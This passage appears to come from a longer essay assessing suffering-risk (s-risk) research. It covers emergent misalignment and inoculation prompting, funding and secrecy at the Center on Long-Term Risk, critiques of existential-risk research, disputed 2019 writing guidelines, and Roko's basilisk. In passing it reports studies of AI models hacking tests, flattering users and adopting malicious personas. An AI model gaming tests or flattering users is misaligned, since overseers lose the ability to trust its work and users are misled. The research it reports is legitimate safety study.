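AI companies have taken up the experiments much more readily than the idea of s-risks. The Center's annual review credits OpenAI, Anthropic and many others with follow-up work on emergent misalignment. Anthropic's researchers used a form of inoculation when they told their cheating model that cheating was acceptable. To stop models from hacking tests and flattering users, a team in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed inoculation prompting at about the same time as Tan and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the paper by Tan and colleagues on its website, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Inoculation Prompting* as a poster for 2026.

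People can use all of this research without having heard of s-risks. For example, a company that sells a programming assistant has an obvious reason to prevent it from recommending poison.

Safe Pareto improvements have spread less. The earlier papers on them that Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite in 2026 have six authors in total, including Sauerberg and Oesterheld. The work has passed review at respected conferences on AI agents and on reasoning, so specialists consider it competent. But with only six authors in about five years, few of those specialists seem to have decided to work on it.

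Outside the field, s-risks get brief treatment. A 2025 survey of AI risks covers them in a short note that readers may skip. The 80,000 Hours profile covers them at greater length and rates them "Sometimes recommended", which is probably the most favourable attention they have had from an organisation that doesn't specialise in them. But both 80,000 Hours and s-risk research grew out of effective altruism, so the profile is weak evidence that the idea has persuaded outsiders.

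### Whether this is progress

Lakatos held that a research programme progresses when its theories predict something unexpected and observation confirms it. The field's output looks different depending on whether one judges it by new, checkable results or by results that support its central claim.

| Output | Can others check it? | How it bears on s-risks | Would it matter to people who don't worry about s-risks? |
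|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems on safe Pareto improvements | Yes, by checking the proofs | They suggest a remedy if threats between AI systems prove to be a danger | Yes, to people who study bargaining |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes, and other teams have found it too | It supports one step, that an AI could become malicious by accident | Yes, to anyone who builds or uses AI |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, and a later check weakened it | It may help to prevent malicious AI | Yes, for the same reason |
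| Training on win-or-lose games and spite | Not until the Center publishes it | It tests a specific worry about deliberate harm | Yes, though less urgently |
| Typologies and philosophical papers | Only by argument | They describe how s-risks might happen | Partly, to philosophers and people who plan space settlement |

The first three rows are real achievements for a field of fewer than 50 people, and they show that s-risk researchers do more than tell frightening stories. But none of these results depends on the s-risk hypothesis. If somebody proved that computers can't suffer, the theorems would still be valid and developers would still want to prevent emergent misalignment.

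S-risk theory also didn't predict emergent misalignment, the most famous of these findings. Betley and colleagues called it "surprising" in their first paper and "unexpected" in *Nature*. After researchers noticed the effect, the Center recognised that it was relevant to a danger it already worried about. That was useful, but it doesn't meet Lakatos's requirement of successful prediction.

The Center on Long-Term Risk seems to have had more than one purpose for its experiments. Its *2025 Plans* said that most of its research effort would go into an "externally legible" subject, meaning one whose value outsiders could recognise. The aims were to gain relevant expertise, work with leading AI companies and build a reputation in one area. This is a sensible strategy for a little-known group, but it means that a *Nature* paper is strong evidence of the researchers' skill and very weak evidence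 about the probability of an s-risk.

The work doesn't depend on the group's ethics either. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she was leaving the Center after six months as interim research director, largely because she didn't share its values. She is not suffering-focused, yet she had helped write several of the papers on personas. A critic can read this as a sign that the experiments are ordinary AI safety research under another name, though a supporter can answer that the subject has attracted capable people with no moral commitment to finding that s-risks are important.

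*A Case for Model Persona Research* says that preventing malicious personas is likely to reduce both extinction and suffering risks. This overlap is an advantage for funders, because their money does some good even if s-risks were never a danger. But it also means that successful experiments provide little evidence about whether s-risks are a danger.

The unpublished work on spite could be more informative. Concern about conflict between AI systems leads to a specific prediction that a model trained on games where one side must lose will later accept a loss to hurt others, and that a copy trained for just as long on cooperative games won't. If this happened, s-risk researchers would have expected the result for their own reasons. If the spite didn't appear, they should think that kind of conflict is somewhat less likely to lead to deliberate cruelty.

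## Funding, secrecy and criticism among the researchers

Outsiders can't check the Center on Long-Term Risk's experiments on spite until it publishes them, but they can look at how s-risk researchers handle money, disagreement and secrets. Researchers who publish their failures and answer their critics may still be wrong, but other people will probably find their mistakes sooner.

### How many people, and whose money

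In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working on suffering risks, and nobody seems to have published a newer estimate. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still small. In late 2025 it reported that departures had made it cut back its community-building work, and that it hoped to hire three to five people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its finances on its *Transparency* page, last updated in October 2026. Volunteers did all the work in 2013, and the group spent $28,422 in 2014. A funding shortfall forced it to shrink its budget in 2023. Its money comes from individuals and from institutions including Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The page links to budgets for recent years, and an earlier version also pointed readers to audited accounts.

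In 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded $1 million over two years to the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity that then ran the Center. That is $500,000 a year, about half of the $994,000 the foundation budgeted for 2020. A group with few large donors has more reason to keep each of them happy, though accounts show only who paid and not what a donor hoped for in return.

### Hearing the same few voices

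In 2002 the political scientist Russell Hardin described extremists as having a "crippled epistemology", meaning that they know very little and the little they know supports their extreme views. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2009), the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule applied the idea to people who believe false and harmful conspiracy theories. They thought most such people were neither mentally ill nor simply irrational. Someone whose friends all say that the CIA shot President Kennedy may be responding sensibly to what he hears.

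Sunstein and Vermeule described two ways a group can come to share a mistake. In a reputational cascade, people keep quiet about their doubts so that others will think well of them. In an informational cascade, people reasonably treat earlier speakers' opinions as evidence.

Suppose that researchers judge one after another whether some scenario is dangerous, and that each one's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. The first says what she thinks. The second agrees if his reading matches hers, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two agree, the third should side with them even when her own reading points the other way, and so should everybody after her. The probability that the first two agree on the wrong answer is

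0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195.

So about a fifth of the time, all fifty members of a small field would adopt the same false view after only two had contributed evidence. If they had formed their opinions separately and then voted, the majority would almost never be wrong.

Sunstein and Vermeule's diagnosis was much less controversial than their proposal that government agents infiltrate extremist groups and introduce other points of view. *Conspiracy Theories and Stylized Facts* (2011) called the proposal outrageous and anti-democratic, and argued that the reasoning behind it was also flawed. Coady (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule on Conspiracy Theories*, objected that they shifted between different meanings of "conspiracy theory". Neither objection changes the danger that cascades pose to small groups of any kind.

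S-risk researchers are at some risk of this. Most came from one movement, they share donors, and they have put most of their work online without peer review. Unlike the citizens of a dictatorship, they can read whatever they like, but that doesn't fully protect them. Sunstein and Vermeule noted that many extremists stay extreme after hearing plenty of opposing views.

The field looks better when judged by what its members have done. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation held a workshop near San Francisco for 21 researchers from AI companies and institutes, including OpenAI and DeepMind, few of whom worked mainly on s-risks. DiGiovanni has argued from inside the Center that nobody knows whether work like the Center's does more good than harm. People in a closed group rarely publish such criticism and keep their jobs. But DiGiovanni questions whether anyone can reduce s-risks, and hardly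 anyone inside the field argues publicly that s-risks are too unlikely to work on, partly because people who reach that conclusion leave to work on something else.

### Criticism of existential-risk research

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at Oxford and Cambridge centres for existential risk, made the broader complaint that the study of existential risk was too narrow. *In Search of a Methodology to Study Existential Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2022) argued that existing approaches were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They repeated the argument in a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

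Cremer and Kemp criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's well-being. Strong longtermism is the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future. Cremer and Kemp didn't claim that every researcher accepts all three, but they found these beliefs throughout the field's best-known books and papers.

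Cremer and Kemp thought these beliefs were built into the definition of existential risk. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently stops humanity from reaching technological maturity. By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubted that many people would put the two in the same category. They cited a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men.

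Cremer and Kemp also objected that researchers tend to study one threat at a time with simple models and then rely on expected value, although people who study disasters and climate change have better tools. Another objection was that much of the field's money comes from millionaires and billionaires. They also warned of "response risk", meaning that researchers who frighten governments may persuade them to do something worse than the danger.

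They proposed that researchers treat how catastrophes happen and how bad extinction would be as separate questions. They also wanted researchers to state their moral assumptions, borrow methods from neighbouring fields, and let a wider public deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

One reply is that scholars should be free to explore unpopular ideas because they don't make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answered that existential-risk scholars seek influence and get it. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risks, and Boris Johnson referred to the philosopher Toby Ord when he was British prime minister. Another reply is that an unpopular view can be correct. Cremer and Kemp accepted this, and said only that relying on a single unrepresentative view is dangerous when nobody knows which moral theory is right. A defender could add that their chapter appeared in an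 anthology on global risk edited by existential-risk researchers, so the field did not exclude its critics.

Only part of this criticism applies to s-risk research. Someone who fears that settling space will multiply suffering is hardly a techno-utopian. But s-risk researchers also rely on longtermism and expected value, and their own moral starting point is a minority view too. The Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *About us* page that its main ethical focus is reducing involuntary suffering, and that large amounts of happiness can't easily outweigh extreme suffering. The Center presents this as compatible with a diverse range of moral views, but nobody has surveyed a cross-section of the world's population about it.

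The study of s-risks would also be harder to separate from ethics than the study of extinction risks. A researcher can describe how an asteroid might kill everyone without deciding how bad that would be. But to say whether something is an s-risk, she needs a view about which beings can suffer and what counts as suffering, though not about how much happiness would make up for it.

Public deliberation has a particular weakness here, because those most affected can't take part. A citizens' panel can include the old, the poor and the ill, but not animals on other planets or digital minds that don't exist yet. Most members of a panel deciding how much factory farming to allow would probably eat factory-farmed products. Asking more people would still help show which policies the living will tolerate, but it would be a less reliable way to protect victims whom most people ignore.

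### The guidelines on gloomy writing

In 2019 some of those involved tried to agree on how to write about the far future. Staff of the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019). Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019). Bostrom, Ord and several organisations, including 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, endorsed Beckstead's guidelines.

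| | Vollmer and colleagues | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Writers who focus on reducing suffering | Writers who focus on existential risk |
| Main request | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying how the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering |
| Treatment of the other side | Include some of the best arguments against your own view | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
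| If cooperation and truth conflict | Choose honesty | Choose truth |

Vollmer and colleagues worried that some readers might turn to violence. They had in mind someone who believes the future will contain more bad than good, thinks he should follow his own calculations whatever other people say, and acts on his beliefs literally. They feared such a person might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. They expected an attempt to fail and to increase suffering, and they knew of no actual case of aggression. They also wanted the rest of effective altruism to trust s-risk researchers, because that trust would bring the researchers more funding, talent and advice.

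They also wrote that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. The best case for working on s-risks would then rest on fairly strong moral assumptions, or on how few people do the work, rather than on a prediction that things will go badly.

The guidelines covered personal blogs, talks and academic publications. Vollmer and colleagues suggested that authors could share riskier texts privately as documents instead of posting them online. The two sets of guidelines also circulated privately at first.

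### Knutsson's objections

Knutsson had worked for the foundation's research institute and was a doctoral student in Stockholm when the foundation showed him both documents in July 2019. He refused to endorse them, asked to be removed from the institute's website, and published an essay about the affair that October.

Knutsson's main concern was the combination of secrecy and money. Open Philanthropy awarded the $1 million grant in the same month. Beckstead, who had written one set of guidelines, was one of the two people who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The other set suggested that authors cite Beckstead's doctoral thesis and works by several people who had endorsed his guidelines. Knutsson said someone at the foundation had told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. From another conversation, he gathered that Open Philanthropy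 might not have made the grant without them.

In November Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on discouraging certain views. He says it replied that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. He also put similar questions to Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, and says he got no answers.

Knutsson also described attempts to influence particular texts. Torges asked him whether he had thought of changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson said no, and Torges dropped the matter. Torges also contacted a philosophy professor who had given a seminar arguing that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall, though Knutsson didn't know what Torges had told the professor.

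The official reason did not convince Knutsson either. He wondered why only pessimists had to be careful, since classical utilitarianism is open to a similar objection about destroying the world. Beckstead warned his own readers against extremism but didn't ask them to stop saying that the future could be wonderful.

Both documents exist, and the dates and Beckstead's two roles are on record, but nobody has shown that the grant was conditional. Knutsson said that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything he described, that he did not mean to accuse anyone at the foundation of malice, and that he had not asked people for comment before publishing. He later corrected a separate claim in the essay about who had written part of a book.

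The foundation gave its account that December in *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*. It published the guidelines and listed its handling of them among its mistakes, saying it should have sought feedback more systematically and released the full text sooner. It also expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. The foundation therefore saw a connection between the guidelines and the money, but it did not say that Open Philanthropy had bought its silence.

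A reader who commented on the plans thought the bargain was lopsided, because suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own values, whereas writers on existential risk only had to mention disasters that they should already have worried about. The foundation replied that both groups had to acknowledge uncertainty, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people. The reader partly accepted this. Beckstead had asked writers to state their moral assumptions, and Cremer and Kemp later demanded something similar.

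Even honest guidelines can mislead the public. Suppose ten researchers write essays arguing that the future will be mostly bad, and ten write essays arguing the opposite. If half of the pessimists share their essays only in private, the public sees five pessimistic essays and ten optimistic ones. Optimism then looks twice as common as pessimism among people who have studied the question, even though nobody has lied.

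This also weakens one piece of evidence in the field's favour, the admission in the Center's own guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. The guidelines gave the guide's writers another reason to sound less gloomy. But the guidelines may no longer have applied by the time the guide came out in 2023, since the foundation had planned to reconsider them at the end of 2020.

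### Roko's basilisk

The best-known attempt to suppress an idea in these circles took place on LessWrong. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment about an AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The threat covered only people who had heard of the idea, so the post seemed to put its readers in danger. The thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills people who look at it.

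The argument is weak. Once the AI exists, it gains nothing by punishing people for not having helped. Roko's reasoning depended on an unusual theory of decision-making, in which the AI would carry out the threat because people in the past could have predicted that it would. Roko also had to assume that this AI would come to exist, rather than one that punishes people for helping.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, rebuked Roko, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for about five years. He later said he had never accepted the argument, but was angry that someone would publish an idea they believed could hurt its readers.

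The ban backfired. People copied the post elsewhere, and journalists found a forbidden idea much more interesting than an obscure argument about decision theory. Many readers assumed that Yudkowsky had deleted the post because his community believed it. The community seemed much like a cult, with a vengeful god, a secret doctrine and a leader who decided what members could read.

The term "s-risk" was not yet in use, and the case for s-risks doesn't depend on the basilisk. But someone who hears about the basilisk first could easily assume that later scenarios about AI and suffering are the same kind of idea.

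### When secrecy is reasonable

An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as instructions for making a deadly virus. If the basilisk argument is wrong, it doesn't fit this definition. It could still frighten people, but the best way to deal with that is to let others explain the mistake, which the ban made harder. Refutation doesn't help against virus instructions that work. Anyone deciding whether to delete something has to guess, often in a hurry, whether it is a real hazard or a frightening mistake.

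Some s-risk research may be hazardous to publish. A detailed account of how to threaten an AI that cares about people could help someone make the threat. Somebody has already built an "AI torture chamber" from published code, so misuse is hard to rule out. But if researchers keep the account secret, they lose the chance for an outsider to notice that the threat wouldn't work.

A researcher who withholds a hazardous text and a believer in a faked Moon landing both appeal to hidden evidence, but the researcher has the text and could show it to a sceptic who agreed to keep it private. The believer says that NASA has the evidence, which he has never seen and can't produce. He also treats the secrecy as a reason to be more confident, whereas an honest researcher should expect outsiders to give no weight to arguments they can't read.

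However, an outsider can't tell the two apart when both say "we have good reasons but can't tell you." Secrecy is less of a problem when it covers only a small part of the case. For example, s-risk researchers can withhold the details of a threat while publishing their reasons for thinking that someone might make one. If they keep those reasons secret too, outsiders have no grounds to believe the conclusion.

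Software researchers who find a security flaw commonly tell the manufacturer first and publish the details about 90 days later, by which time the manufacturer should have fixed it. This is a useful compromise between secrecy and openness, but s-risk researchers often have no equivalent of the manufacturer to tell and no date after which publication becomes safe. They could still show withheld work to critics.

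The foundation did something like this in 2019, when it circulated nine internal articles and working papers among participants in its workshops. However, people who accept an invitation to a workshop on s-risks are unlikely to be the harshest readers. Knutsson would have been a harsher one, but he says that after the foundation revised its guidelines, it refused to let him see the July version again. He suspected that the revision had softened the most troubling passages. An old draft of advice on tone could hardly have helped anyone cause suffering, so the risk of spreading dangerous information is not a convincing reason to withhold it.
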